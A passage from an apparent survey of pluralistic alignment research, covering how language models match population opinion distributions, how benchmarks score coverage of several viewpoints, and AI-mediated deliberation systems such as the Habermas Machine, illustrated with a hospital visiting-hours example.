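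*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) applied the same approach to other countries. Its test, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions from two international surveys. The one Anthropic model tested gave answers most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy mattered more, the model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose it.

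Asking the model how a Russian would answer brought its answers closer to Russian opinion, while asking the questions in Russian didn't. But the model sometimes exaggerated Russian views. For example, it gave a 73.9% probability to the answer that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable, which about 31% of Russians chose.

These early results are better evidence that human feedback narrows a model's answers than that it favours a particular group. Santurkar and colleagues compared commercial models that probably differed in several ways besides the feedback. Durmus and colleagues varied the amount of RLHF and, to their surprise, found no strong effect on whose opinions the model's answers resembled.

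Later models show the same narrowing. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) compared pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 on seven datasets, most of them records of how people had answered a question. The average JS divergence from the target was 0.083 for the pretrained versions and 0.228 for the instruction-tuned ones. The instruction-tuned version was further from the target in 20 of the 21 comparisons, all except Llama on a synthetic task about random draws. These figures make the pretrained models look somewhat better than they were, because only about half of their probability went to valid answers, and Sorensen and colleagues rescaled that half before comparing it with the target.

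Instruction tuning also made models harder to steer with examples. When given examples of the desired output, such as one person's earlier answers, the instruction-tuned versions predicted the next output significantly less accurately than the untuned versions in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurately in 7. Sorensen and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that training on tasks with a single right answer leaves a model with tendencies that a few examples can't overcome.

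### Training on the shares themselves

If training on single preferred answers narrows a model, a developer can train it on the shares of people who gave each answer. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, did this with a dataset called SubPOP. Its training part has 3,229 Pew questions, with the answers of 22 American groups. Each prompt names a group, such as people living in the South, and asks a question. The model assigns a probability to each answer letter, and training reduces this loss:

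L = average of KL(people's shares ‖ model's probabilities)

With the terms in this order, the loss is very large when the model almost rules out an answer that many people give. For the hospital's 60/40 target, using natural logarithms, a model that assigns A a probability of 90% has a loss of 0.31, and one that assigns it 99% has a loss of 1.18.

On Pew questions from outside the training data, this training lowered the Wasserstein distance for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 from 0.138 with the best prompt to 0.094. Giving every answer the same probability would give a distance of 0.178. A fresh sample of the same respondents would differ from the original by about 0.031, so training closed roughly two-fifths of the gap between the best prompt and that limit. The gain was larger on questions from the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs.

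A model could improve on such a test by giving answers closer to those of Americans in general, whichever group the prompt names. Suh and colleagues checked for this by comparing the model's predictions for one level of education with real people's answers at another. After training, the mismatch grew as the two levels got further apart, as it does between real people, a pattern that was absent before training. The trained model also improved about as much for age groups that weren't in its training data as for the groups that were.

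### Giving the model a person or a group

SubPOP identifies a group to the model only by name. *Group Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2023) instead lets a model infer a group's views from some of the group's answers. The method leaves the language model unchanged and adds a small separate network. The language model turns each question and possible answer into a list of numbers. Each training step picks a group, randomly splits the questions it has answered into two parts, and gives the network the group's preferences on one part, from which it must predict the rest. After training on many groups, the network can predict a new group's preferences from a few answers, without further training.

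The hospital's night nurses might answer ten questions about life on the ward, and the network would estimate how many night nurses favour each visiting rule. A group can also be a single person. Zhao and colleagues report that their method beat the best alternative by an average of 7.1% for 22 US groups and 8.4% for 14 countries.

The network can replace the reward model in RLHF, so that an answer's score r(y, g) also depends on the person or group g. The quiet patients' score would be highest for B and everyone else's for A, and neither preference would override the other. But conditioning on a group doesn't preserve disagreement within it. If 70% of the night nurses prefer B, a model trained to maximise the nurses' score will still learn to answer B every time. To preserve the minority's preference, a developer has to train on the 70/30 split or condition on smaller groups, which will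 have less data.

She could also group people by their values instead of their demographics. *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, a 2025 doctoral thesis, describes a method that compresses a person's ratings into a "value profile", a short written description of the values that could have led to those ratings. It then tests how well the profile predicts the person's ratings. The profiles kept more than 70% of the predictive information in the original ratings. Grouping people by similar profiles also predicted ratings far better than dividing them into the same number of demographic groups.

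A patient could read her profile and dispute it, which she can't do with a list of numbers. But Wu and Bodhwani warn that a summary can predict someone's choices without describing a value she really holds. For example, a profile might describe a patient as valuing order when she just wants to sleep.

### Several models, or one trained on many tasks

Modular Pluralism gives each community its own model. As Suh and colleagues describe it, developers train several language models on different communities' texts, each model produces an opinion, and another model combines them. When the system predicts shares, the combination is usually a weighted average:

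P(y) = α₁P₁(y) + α₂P₂(y) + … + αₖPₖ(y), where the weights add up to 1

If each of the hospital's two groups had a perfect model, weighting the models 0.6 and 0.4 would reproduce the 60/40 split, while weighting them equally would give 50/50. If the developer replaced the quiet patients' model with separate models for surgical and elderly patients, equal weights would give B two-thirds of the probability, even though nobody had changed their mind. If a group has no model, its views will be missing whatever weights the developer chooses.

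Suh and colleagues compared Modular Pluralism with their own method. Modular Pluralism cut the error in predicting a group's most common answer from 72.7% to 55.6%, but its Wasserstein distance was 0.285, worse than giving every answer the same probability. They attribute the poor distance to the combining model, which was instruction-tuned and tended to concentrate probability on a few answers. A rival team's implementation may not show a method at its best, but the result shows that a system can get better at predicting the most common opinion while misjudging how many people hold it.

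Spectrum tuning trains one model on many tasks that have no single right output. Sorensen and colleagues collected more than 90 such tasks from over 40 sources, including survey answers, poems and random numbers. Each training sequence has a description of a task followed by several outputs in random order, such as one person's answers to different questions. The model learns to predict only the outputs. For the first output, it has only the description, so it does best by spreading its probability over everything that fits. For later ones, it can use the earlier outputs to work out whose answers these are. A fifth of the sequences have no description, so the model has to rely on the earlier outputs alone.

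The training starts from a pretrained model and goes through the data once. On the seven datasets, it reduced the average JS divergence from 0.083 to 0.069. It beat the pretrained model in 10 of the 21 comparisons, matched it in 10 and did worse in one. It also raised the probability that the model gave to valid answers from about half to more than 90%. But on standard tests with one correct answer, the spectrum-tuned models did about as well as the pretrained models and generally worse than the instruction-tuned ones. Sorensen and colleagues say the goals of giving the best single reply and covering the range of replies may conflict so deeply that developers will need separate models.

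### How far the training carries over

Nobody has survey data on every question a model might face, so it matters whether a model trained on some questions also improves on others. Jo (2026) tested this in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, with a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. He used 70% of the OpinionQA questions for training, 15% to choose the best version of the model, and 15% for testing. The average Wasserstein distance fell from 0.22 before training to 0.12 on the training questions and 0.13 on the test questions.

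Jo also tried changing the untrained model's "temperature", a setting that can make its probabilities more even or less even without changing their order. The best single setting reduced the distance to 0.17. Choosing the best setting for each question reduced it to 0.11, though this requires knowing the real answers in advance. Much of the original error therefore came from overconfidence, which a developer can partly correct without teaching the model anything about people's opinions.

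A random split puts similar questions in both the training and the test set, so Jo also trained the model on one topic at a time and tested it on seven others. The model improved on all but one of these combinations. The gains were largest for related topics, as when training on questions about COVID-19 or politics improved answers about trust in institutions.

Open-ended questions were harder. Jo used 8,714 questions from the game show *Family Feud*, which asks 100 people to name, for example, something people read besides books. The average total variation distance on new questions fell by 0.07, to 0.67, which is still a poor match. The share of questions for which none of the model's 100 sampled answers matched any of the people's answers fell from 30% to about 20%.

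The training also had side effects. Training on OpinionQA made the model worse at a general-knowledge test, while training on *Family Feud* made it better at that test but worse at creative writing, where it cut off about one story in three and told jokes without a punchline. Jo's workshop paper covers only one very small model, and larger models may react differently. But a developer who trains a model to match opinions evidently has to check what else has changed.

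### Matching the total but not the groups

Wu and Bodhwani give an example of a model that swaps two groups' opinions. The groups are the same size and answer a question with two options. Option A is chosen by 80% of the first group and 20% of the second, but the model predicts 20% for the first and 80% for the second. Overall, both the population and the model's predictions split 50/50, so the total variation distance between them is 0. Within each group, the distance is 0.6.

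That model would forecast a referendum perfectly, but a politician who used it to learn what each group thinks would get the two groups' opinions swapped. A developer who claims that a model represents groups has to test its answers for each one. The smaller the group, the less certain the real share of its members who hold each opinion. If only 20 night nurses answered the survey, a difference of ten percentage points between the model and the nurses amounts to two people.

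A model can also omit an opinion entirely and still have a small distance. Wu and Bodhwani imagine a group that splits 70%, 20% and 10% over three answers, and a model that predicts 70%, 30% and 0%. The total variation distance is only 0.1, but the model predicts that nobody holds a view that one person in ten holds. They recommend reporting separately whether a model still gives rare answers.

### Advice by lottery

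The main objection is that a model shouldn't advise people by drawing opinions at random. A manager who asks about visiting hours may hear A on Monday and B on Tuesday, although nothing about the ward has changed. If a tenth of the public believes that noise doesn't disturb sleep, a model that matches the public will tell the manager so one time in ten.

One model may advise thousands of hospitals, and if it always recommends B, they may all end up with the same rule. A lottery would preserve some variety, but that doesn't help a ward that draws the wrong rule, because each hospital needs one that suits its own patients.

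The better reply is that matching a population is a target for predicting opinions and for auditing models. Suh and colleagues want to predict survey answers so that researchers can try out a questionnaire, or decide which groups to sample more heavily, before surveying real people. How far anyone can trust such predictions is a separate question. For auditing, Santurkar and colleagues used their OpinionQA test and found that every model they tested matched people over 65 and widowed people poorly, which gave developers a reason to look at who had supplied their feedback. They meant the test as a probe and warned developers not to optimise for it indiscriminately.

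One of Jo's results supports that warning. After training on OpinionQA had brought the model's multiple-choice answers much closer to Americans', he asked it in ordinary language what it thought about subjects including the death penalty and universal healthcare. He saw no difference between its answers and the untrained model's. A developer could therefore raise a model's score on a survey test without changing the answer the manager gets when typing a question about visiting hours.

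Wu and Bodhwani distinguish between learning what people believe and deciding how a system should act on it. A hospital could use one model to estimate how many relatives would object to B, and another to help the manager draft the rule. The first should be able to report that 60% of relatives prefer A, but the second shouldn't choose between A and B at random.

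## Setting out several views in one answer

A model could set out the whole disagreement in every answer, instead of drawing one opinion at random for each manager. This is the aim of Overton pluralism. Its supporters want each serious view to appear in a form its holders would accept, and they leave the judgement to the reader.

John Stuart Mill made the classic argument for hearing every side in *On Liberty* (1859). He thought that someone who knows only her own side of a question doesn't fully understand even that side, because she can't say why the opposing reasons fail. He added that she must hear those reasons from people who believe them, since a teacher who rejects a view tends to state it weakly. The argument matters more when one model talks to millions of people, because a slanted summary misleads them all in the same direction. But Mill's second point is awkward for a model, which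 can only state views second-hand. One way to address it is to require that people who hold a view accept the model's wording of it.

### An answer for the manager

Suppose the hospital manager has told the model how people rank the three visiting rules and what reasons they gave. A good answer might read:

> About 60% of the people affected want overnight visitors in every room. Patients are often most frightened at night, and a relative who sits with them may notice that something is wrong before the staff do. Some relatives work all day and can't come at any other time. If you allow visitors only in single rooms, patients in shared rooms will spend the night alone because of where their bed is. The other 40% want overnight visitors in single rooms only. They are ill and can't leave, and a whispered conversation two metres away can keep them awake until morning. They don't want to stop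 anyone having company, but they would rather have no overnight visitors at all than have them in every room. You can find out how noisy the shared rooms are after midnight, and whether you have enough single rooms for the patients who most need company. You will still have to decide how much one patient's sleep matters compared with another's company.

The answer introduces each view with the situation of the people who hold it. It mentions the ban only as a second choice, because nobody ranks it first. A model that had only the rankings would have to infer the reasons and might get them wrong. For example, some patients may want single rooms for privacy and hardly notice the noise.

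### Letting the holders judge

In 2011 the economist Bryan Caplan proposed a way to check whether someone understands a view she rejects. He called it the ideological Turing test, after Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether its written answers could pass for a person's. She answers questions as if she held the view, and people who hold it try to tell her answers from those of other believers. She passes if they can't. For example, a nurse who dislikes night visitors would pass if relatives couldn't tell her case for allowing them from one written by another relative.

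This test is good at catching caricature. A manager might think "some patients prefer quiet" is a fair summary, but a patient who hasn't slept for three nights would not. But a writer can pass by repeating familiar slogans, so passing doesn't guarantee that the reader gets the best reasons for a view.

OvertonBench, the benchmark in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), also relies on the judgements of people who hold the views. The researchers recruited 1,208 people in the United States and gave each three of 60 questions. Participants wrote their own view, rated from 1 to 5 how well answers from eight models represented it, and voted on statements that other participants had written. The researchers grouped people who voted alike and treated each group as one viewpoint. People approved of 85% of the statements from their own group and 49% of those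 from other groups, which suggests that the groups reflect real differences.

An answer covers a viewpoint if the people who hold that viewpoint give the answer an average rating of at least 4. A model's score is the share of viewpoints it covers, averaged over the questions. The eight models averaged 0.39, and combining the best of all eight would have given 0.69. Covering exactly one viewpoint per question would have given 0.17, so the models did more than take one side. But on gun control, where the researchers found six viewpoints, OpenAI's o4-mini covered two and the other seven models covered none.

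The rankings also depended on the topic. OpenAI's o4-mini came first on the 15 political questions and second to last on the other 45, while DeepSeek V3 came last on the political questions and first on the rest. The scores are fairly rough, because only about 60 people answered each question and some "viewpoints" belonged to a single person.

Because such studies are expensive, Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested whether Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro could predict people's ratings on the political questions. Its predictions were off by an average of 0.66 points, only slightly better than the 0.70 from averaging the same person's ratings of the other answers. It reproduced the ranking of models fairly well, with a correlation of 0.88, but it gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the highest coverage of the eight, while people's ratings put it seventh. A developer who relied on Gemini's predictions could choose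 a model that leaves many people feeling unrepresented.

### Coverage and validity

OvertonBench measures coverage, but Wu and Bodhwani argue that evaluators also need to measure validity. Let H be the set of views that people support or consider defensible, and M the set of views in the model's answer. The vertical bars mean the number of views in a set, and M ∩ H contains the views that are in both:

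Coverage = |M ∩ H| / |H|

Validity = |M ∩ H| / |M|

Suppose people at the hospital hold four distinct views about night visitors. An answer that sets out only two of them has a coverage of 50% and a validity of 100%. Another answer lists ten views, including all four real ones and six that nobody holds, such as charging visitors by the hour. Its coverage is 100% and its validity is 40%. A model can raise its coverage by adding guesses until some of them match. A test that measures only coverage would rank the longer answer first, even though the manager might waste time preparing to discuss hourly charges that nobody supports.

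Evaluators also have to avoid counting the same view twice, which is difficult. In *PERSPECTRA*, Nie, Omoomi and colleagues (2026) took 762 opinions on 100 topics from the debate website Kialo. They used GPT-4o to rewrite each one as five different Reddit-style comments, for a total of 3,810. In one task, a model read several of these comments joined together and had to count the different opinions in them. The best of 12 models was right 36% of the time, compared with 44% for people.

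All 12 models failed on 47 of the 500 passages, and about 72% of those wrong answers were too high. In one passage, four of the eight texts made the same point, that schools enforce conformity in ways that harm students' mental health. A model that treats different wording as a different opinion could count that point four times. If it also writes answers that way, the manager may read three versions of the case for A and think A has three times as many arguments.

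Nie and colleagues also tested whether models and people could tell if a mixed passage leaned for or against a claim. GPT-4o, the best of the models, scored 76%, compared with 86% for people. Of the 34 passages that every model got wrong, 20 began by conceding a point to the other side. That is worrying because a fair statement of a view often makes such concessions, so a model checking its own summary could mistake which side the summary supports. The benchmark tests how models read opinions, not how they write about them, and newer models may do better.

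An earlier test in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) used a language model to sort answers to yes-or-no questions into "yes", "no", "both" and "other", which required no counting. This method is simple, but an answer might get "both" with one grudging sentence for the other side, and the hospital's three options don't fit the categories.

### Rewarding a model for covering more views

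Developers can use coverage as a training target. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) trained small models to give several views without being asked. They started with ValuePrism, a collection of social situations with perspectives that a language model wrote and people reviewed. They removed near-duplicates and added perspectives until each situation had at least five reference views.

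The model first learns from 16,000 examples to write a list of views followed by a summary for the reader. It then writes several answers to the same question, and each answer receives a reward:

R = 1.5 × coverage + 0.3 × uniqueness + format

Coverage is the share of reference views that the list matches. Uniqueness is the number of distinct views in the list divided by the number of entries. In practice, the rewards for coverage and uniqueness rise in steps, to maximums of 1.5 and 0.3 respectively. Following the required format earns up to 0.2. Training makes an answer more likely if its reward is above the group average and less likely if it is below, subject to the usual RLHF penalty.

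To measure coverage, a separate small model scores how similar each entry is to each reference view. The procedure pairs an entry with a view if each is the other's closest match and they are similar enough, then sets both aside and looks for the next pair. This stops one vague sentence from counting as several views. When Fu and colleagues dropped the rule, a three-billion-parameter model's score on questions with five reference views fell from 54.6 to 39.4.

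Without the uniqueness reward, the model's answers kept getting longer during training, apparently because a longer list had more chances to match something. Adding the reward stopped this growth, but it only discourages repetition, so the model can still invent distinct views without lowering its reward. Suppose there are five reference views, and a correctly formatted answer lists four different views, three of which match. Ignoring the steps, its reward is 1.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.4. If the model adds a fifth view that nobody holds, the reward is still 1.4 as long as the new view differs from the others. If the added view matches the fourth reference view, the reward rises to 1.7.

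A developer could lower the score for each entry that matches no reference view, but this would also penalize the model for including a real view missing from the reference list. The penalty makes sense only if the list is nearly complete, and a list written by a language model may not be.

Fu and colleagues tested the trained models on other situations from the same dataset, using a separate model to estimate how strongly each answer implied the reference views. The three-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 scored 27.2 when prompted for several views, and 46.7 after training without such a prompt. OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.4 scored 39.2 with the prompt. On OvertonBench's questions, with another Gemini model as the judge, the small model improved only from 0.326 to 0.359, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.441. Training probably taught the small model something about covering views in general, but a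 good part of its gain on the first test seems to come from learning how views are worded in that dataset.

### Writing one draft for each value

*VISPA* (Zheng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for getting several views from a model without retraining it. The method starts with 31 values, including benevolence, tradition, karma and utilitarianism. A classifier scores each value's relevance to the question and selects the top six. The system then writes a separate draft for each of the six, and a language model combines the drafts into one answer.

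To make a draft express a value, the system changes the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes inside its layers while processing text:

new activation = old activation + λ × direction for the value

The researchers find each direction by comparing the model's activations on pairs of texts that differ in their stance on the value. The number λ controls how strongly the system pushes the draft in that direction. Separate drafts are necessary because pushing one text towards several values at once makes the output unstable and weakens each value.

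On a set of healthcare scenarios, VISPA raised the share of expected values that appeared in the answers from 20.8% to 35.9% for Llama 2 7B and from 26.7% to 34.9% for ChatGPT. Ethos, a rival method that prompts a model to play several characters, did better than VISPA with both Qwen models. Two volunteers compared answers to 100 scenarios and preferred VISPA's to the unmodified model's 84% of the time.

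The selection step seems to contribute less than the separate drafts. With six values chosen at random, coverage was within 2.5 percentage points of the full system's for five of the six models tested, and slightly higher for one of them.

A value also differs from a viewpoint. For a scenario about destroying an oil rig to save 100 babies from dying of cancer, the benchmark lists the relevant values as protection of life, property rights, environmental protection and the rule of law. VISPA selected benevolence, justice, virtue ethics, harmfulness, utilitarianism and achievement. A draft about justice might mention the rig's owners, but nothing ensures that it will. In the hospital example, people on both sides could appeal to benevolence, so the manager wouldn't learn from a paragraph about benevolence that some patients can't sleep.

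### What developers ask of their own models

AI companies have adopted parts of this position. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its general-access Claude models to behave, the company says it wants Claude to take seriously the perspective of people who would object to its actions. It also wants Claude to be able to argue for positions it doesn't hold in terms their supporters would recognise, which is close to asking it to pass an ideological Turing test. *Two Surprising Things About Claude's Constitution* quotes Anthropic's hope that Claude will be "rightly seen as fair and trustworthy by people across the political spectrum", and observes that the constitution mostly avoids taking a stand on specific values.

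OpenAI publishes similar rules in its Model Spec. In the 2025 versions, it asked its models to describe the significant views on a contested question fairly and, by default, without taking a side. It also warned against false balance.

Anthropic and OpenAI both published tests of political even-handedness in 2025. Anthropic's test gives a model pairs of requests from opposite political sides, and another model grades whether it answers both with equal care and willingness to help. The test separately records whether an answer acknowledges opposing views and whether the model refuses. OpenAI's test includes questions on each topic in wording that ranges from liberal to conservative, and a grading model checks the answers for faults such as covering only one side or presenting a political opinion as the model's own.

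These tests can find a model that writes a good essay for one party and a weak one for the other. But a model could treat both sides equally by writing a one-sided essay for each, and neither reader would see several views. A grading model may also accept a summary that people who hold the view would reject. And because the tests concern political divisions, they wouldn't show that an answer about visiting hours had left out the patients who can't sleep.

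Comparing what a model tells different users is still worthwhile. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) introduces a test that splits people's written responses into separate claims and checks how many of those claims a model's answer covers. Models covered fewer claims when they were told what the user believed. A manager who mentions that he favours A may therefore get a less complete case for B, although he probably needs to hear it more than someone who hasn't made up his mind.

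### False balance

The most familiar objection is that giving several views in one answer can make a weak view look as respectable as a strong one. Suppose a relative supports A because she believes noise doesn't disturb sleep. If the model presents her belief and the medical evidence as two opinions, it misleads the manager about a fact.

The model can instead report what she wants and why, then correct the mistake. She may rate this answer low because it contradicts her. People who hold a view should therefore judge whether the model has stated their reasons properly, but they shouldn't be able to veto what it presents as fact. OvertonBench's single rating doesn't separate these judgements.

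Scores can encourage false balance too. On a question about gay conversion, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer satisfied groups containing 82% of the participants, but its coverage was only 0.15 because 11 small groups each counted as much as a large one. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also report a score that weights each group by its size, which reduces the problem but gives developers little reason to care whether a model mentions a small minority. Under either score, someone still has to decide which views to include.

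### Lists and compromises

Another objection is that listing views doesn't involve thinking from anyone's standpoint. In Arendt's representative thinking, a person imagines being in several positions and then forms an opinion of her own. A model can write "some people value company, while others value rest" without working out what either group would say about a shared room. Zheng and colleagues make a similar complaint about Ethos. In a scenario about removing a tumour, it listed ethical frameworks without prioritising them, while their own method discussed informed consent and the risks of surgery.

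It is reasonable to leave the judgment to the manager if the answer gives him enough to judge with, including what each group would accept as a second choice and which facts could change the decision. Five separate paragraphs that don't compare the views wouldn't give him this. A manager who has to set a rule tonight may also want a recommendation. The model can give one if he asks, provided it identifies whose interests the recommendation puts first.

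A model might also blend the views until nobody recognises their own. "Visitors are welcome as long as they don't disturb others" sounds fair to everyone, but it doesn't settle whether a husband can stay in a shared room. Fu and colleagues' method and VISPA both end by summarising several views, and specific demands can easily be lost in that step.

People who hold each view should notice this when they rate an answer, whereas a test of neutrality might reward it. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared their results with those of an earlier study in which people judged the political slant of models' answers. Models that covered more viewpoints tended to seem more slanted, with a correlation of −0.41. The comparison included only seven models, so this could easily be chance. Still, an answer may well seem neutral because it leaves out the specific points that would annoy someone.

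A summary can mislead even when it mentions every option. The hospital's option B, single-room visiting, is the first choice of the patients who need quiet, although it looks like a compromise between allowing visitors everywhere and allowing none. If the model calls it the middle option, the manager may think those patients were asking for a ban.

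## Asking the people concerned

The simplest argument for getting viewpoints from the people who hold them is that they can correct misleading descriptions of their views. A manager who reads that single rooms are the "middle option" can't tell that the description is misleading, but any of the patients who asked for quiet could correct it. People also change their minds when they hear from others, so their answers to last year's survey may not match what they would think after a conversation.

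*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how the US changed its system for allocating donated kidneys. In the early 2000s, the system considered how long patients had waited and how many years of life a transplant was likely to add. Critics asked whether this was unfair to older people and whether it ignored how urgently some patients needed a kidney. The organisers of a public consultation invited everyone affected to take part. The consultation led to a new formula with ten variables, which doctors and patient groups praised, but the process took 20 years. Several research groups have tried to use language models to make such consultations faster and larger.

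### Habermas on real argument

Jürgen Habermas gave this position its best-known philosophical form. According to his discourse principle, a norm is valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it as a participant in a rational discussion. He adds that a moral norm is valid only if everyone affected could accept the effects it would foreseeably have on each person's interests if people generally followed it.

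Such a discussion has to meet strict conditions. Nobody with something relevant to say may be left out, everyone must have an equal chance to speak, and people must mean what they say. Only the better argument may move them, not threats or rank, so a night nurse who keeps quiet because the manager writes her appraisal hasn't agreed to his rule. Habermas knows that real discussions fall short of these conditions, but he thinks people already assume them whenever they argue seriously, and can therefore criticise a discussion that violates them.

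Kant's judge and Rawls's chooser can both reach their conclusions alone. Habermas thinks this is a mistake, partly because a person thinking alone can't tell whether she has found a rule for everyone or only generalised her own outlook. In a real discussion, she still has to consider other people's standpoints, but they can correct her when she gets them wrong.

His other reason is that although each person has the last word on her own interests, she describes them in terms she shares with others, and their questions can change her description. Suppose a patient says she needs the ward free of visitors. A nurse asks what wakes her, and she realises it is the light from the door. The manager couldn't have discovered this by imagining himself in her bed, since she didn't know it herself.

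The principle still refers to what people could agree to under good conditions, but the hospital needs a rule tonight. Habermas accepts that people often have to stop talking and vote. He regards a majority decision as a pause in the discussion, which the minority can accept for now because they may reopen the question later.

It is also hard in practice to count everyone equally, include nearly everyone and have them think the issue through together, a problem the political scientist James Fishkin calls a trilemma. A national election does the first two but not the third. A citizens' assembly gives people time to deliberate, but it includes only a small representative group. An online forum lets anyone join a discussion, but organised groups can dominate it.

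### Training a model to draft an agreement

In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues tested whether a language model could write statements that people who disagree would endorse. They recruited 3,211 people in the UK, put them in small groups, and had the members of each group write their opinions on a question, such as whether to lower speed limits. DeepMind's Chinchilla model drafted 16 statements from these opinions. A reward model then used each member's written opinion to predict how strongly that member would agree with each draft, whereas ordinary RLHF doesn't score drafts separately for each person.

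A welfare function combined the members' predicted scores u₁ to uₙ:

W = [(1/n) Σ uᵢ^(1−α)]^(1/(1−α))

When α is 0, W is the average score, as in Harsanyi's rule. As α grows, W approaches the lowest score, as under maximin. For the ward's policies X (10, 10 and 1) and Y (6 each), X wins at α = 0 by 7 to 6. At α = 1, where the formula becomes the geometric mean, Y wins by 6 to about 4.6. In the experiment, though, people's ratings did not differ reliably between statements selected by different welfare functions. Perhaps few sets of drafts contained a choice as stark as the one between X and Y.

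Members rated the drafts for quality and for how much they agreed with them. The researchers trained the drafting model on the statements rated high in quality and the reward model on the agreement ratings, then repeated the cycle. In the evaluation, members of a group took different sides on about half of the questions. On 41% of those questions, the trained model produced at least one statement that every member agreed with at least somewhat.

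The researchers also secretly left some members' opinions out of the model's input. Those members agreed with the resulting statements about half a point less than the others did on a seven-point scale, but rated the statements' quality about the same. This suggests that the model was using what people had written rather than just producing sentences that anyone would like.

### The Habermas Machine

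Some of the same researchers then built a system called the Habermas Machine and tested it in experiments with 5,734 people in the UK (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*).

In a typical round, about five people each spend five minutes writing a short opinion in private. One model drafts many possible group statements, and a personalised reward model predicts how each member would rank them. The system counts these predicted rankings as votes, using a rule that prevents near-copies of a statement from splitting each other's support. Members then rank the leading statements themselves and write private critiques of the winner. The system drafts revised statements from the opinions and critiques, runs another simulated election, and asks the members to rank the results. Finally, they choose between the best original statement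 and the best revised one. The round takes about 15 minutes, and the members never speak to one another.

To compare the system with people, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each the mediator. Mediators were trained and could earn a generous bonus if the group preferred their statement. Participants chose the machine's statement 56% of the time and the mediator's 44%. They also endorsed the machine's statements more strongly, even after the researchers allowed for the fact that these were somewhat longer. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but their ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority view.

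That is a modest lead over amateurs, and it is weak evidence of how the machine would compare with professional mediators. The machine also produced a statement in seconds, while a human mediator took several minutes. That difference in speed matters more for a consultation with thousands of people.

The critique round is the best evidence that people can improve how a system portrays them. Participants preferred the revised statement in 64% to 68% of cases. They might have preferred it only because they had put more work into it, so Tessler and colleagues ran another experiment in which everyone wrote critiques but the machine used the critiques only some of the time. Groups still gave higher rankings to the statements that used them.

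Critiques also gave minority opinions more weight in the groups' statements. The researchers estimated this weight using a numerical measure of each text's position. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones.

Participants' own opinions also moved closer together, although they reported no change of view in 60% of rounds. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the shares on each side, so a group split 80 to 20 scores 60 points. Agreement rose by about eight points on average, and in one set of groups the share that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%. Majorities grew more often than minorities, but the researchers found no sign that a larger number of majority-leaning statements caused this.

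In another experiment, 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without any group statement, and their agreement didn't measurably increase. This complicates the claim that people change their minds when they hear others, since agreement did increase when people worked on a common text. Views also converged in the rounds where a human mediator's statement won, so the procedure may matter more than whether an AI wrote the statement.

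Tessler and colleagues repeated the exercise with a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people who were representative of the UK in age, gender, ethnicity, class and region. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes all 5,734 participants as a representative sample, but most came from an online recruitment platform. The assembly met for an hour a week for three weeks and discussed nine questions. Support for making asylum easier rose from 39% to 51%, and support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%. Views on Brexit didn't change. These results matched the earlier ones, but a repetition by an independent team would be more convincing.

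### One statement or several

The Habermas Machine looks for a single statement that a whole group can endorse. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) instead produce a short list of statements, each setting out a complete viewpoint, and prove that the list represents every large enough group that shares a view.

Suppose five statements are to represent 100 people. The method assigns 20 people to each statement, so any 20 people who share a view have a claim to one. Their guarantee, balanced justified representation, is that if at least 20 people would each rate the same statement 5 or more, at least one of them is assigned a statement they rate 5 or more. The same holds for any other rating in place of 5.

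The method looks for the statement that a group of 20 people would like best, judging each possible group by its least satisfied member. It adds that statement to the list, assigns it to those 20 people, and removes them. It then repeats the process with the remaining people until everyone has a statement.

Suppose 20 people have the complaint above. When the method first removed one of them, all 20 were still waiting, so it could have picked the statement that they would each rate 5 or more. It must therefore have picked a statement that its chosen 20 people each rated 5 or more. The person it removed was among the chosen 20, so she cannot have the complaint.

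If the hospital's 100 people were as united as their rankings suggest, the 60 who want visitors in every room would get three of the five statements and the 40 who need quiet would get two. The method could word the three differently, for instance by focusing on dying patients or relatives who work all day. But eight deaf patients who all worry about staff waking them in the dark would not be entitled to a statement.

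The guarantee assumes that a language model can predict ratings perfectly and always find the best statement. In tests, GPT-4o's predictions were off by 0.93 points on a seven-point scale, and it ordered two differing ratings correctly 87% of the time. A follow-up with the same main title, *Generative Social Choice* (2025), proves a weaker guarantee that allows for such errors. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) compares several methods and calls this approach the only one so far with a provable guarantee of representation.

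Fish and colleagues tested their method on opinions about abortion. They drew five statements from the written opinions of 100 US residents, then matched 100 new participants to the statements in groups of equal size. Of the new participants, 84 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one said it did so less than "well". This is a good result on a question that divides Americans, but the method describes the disagreement without changing it, and participants did not have to respond to one another.

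### From public statements to a trained model

The systems described so far produce text for people to read. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) instead used public input to train a model. It adapted Anthropic's Constitutional AI method by taking the written principles from the public.

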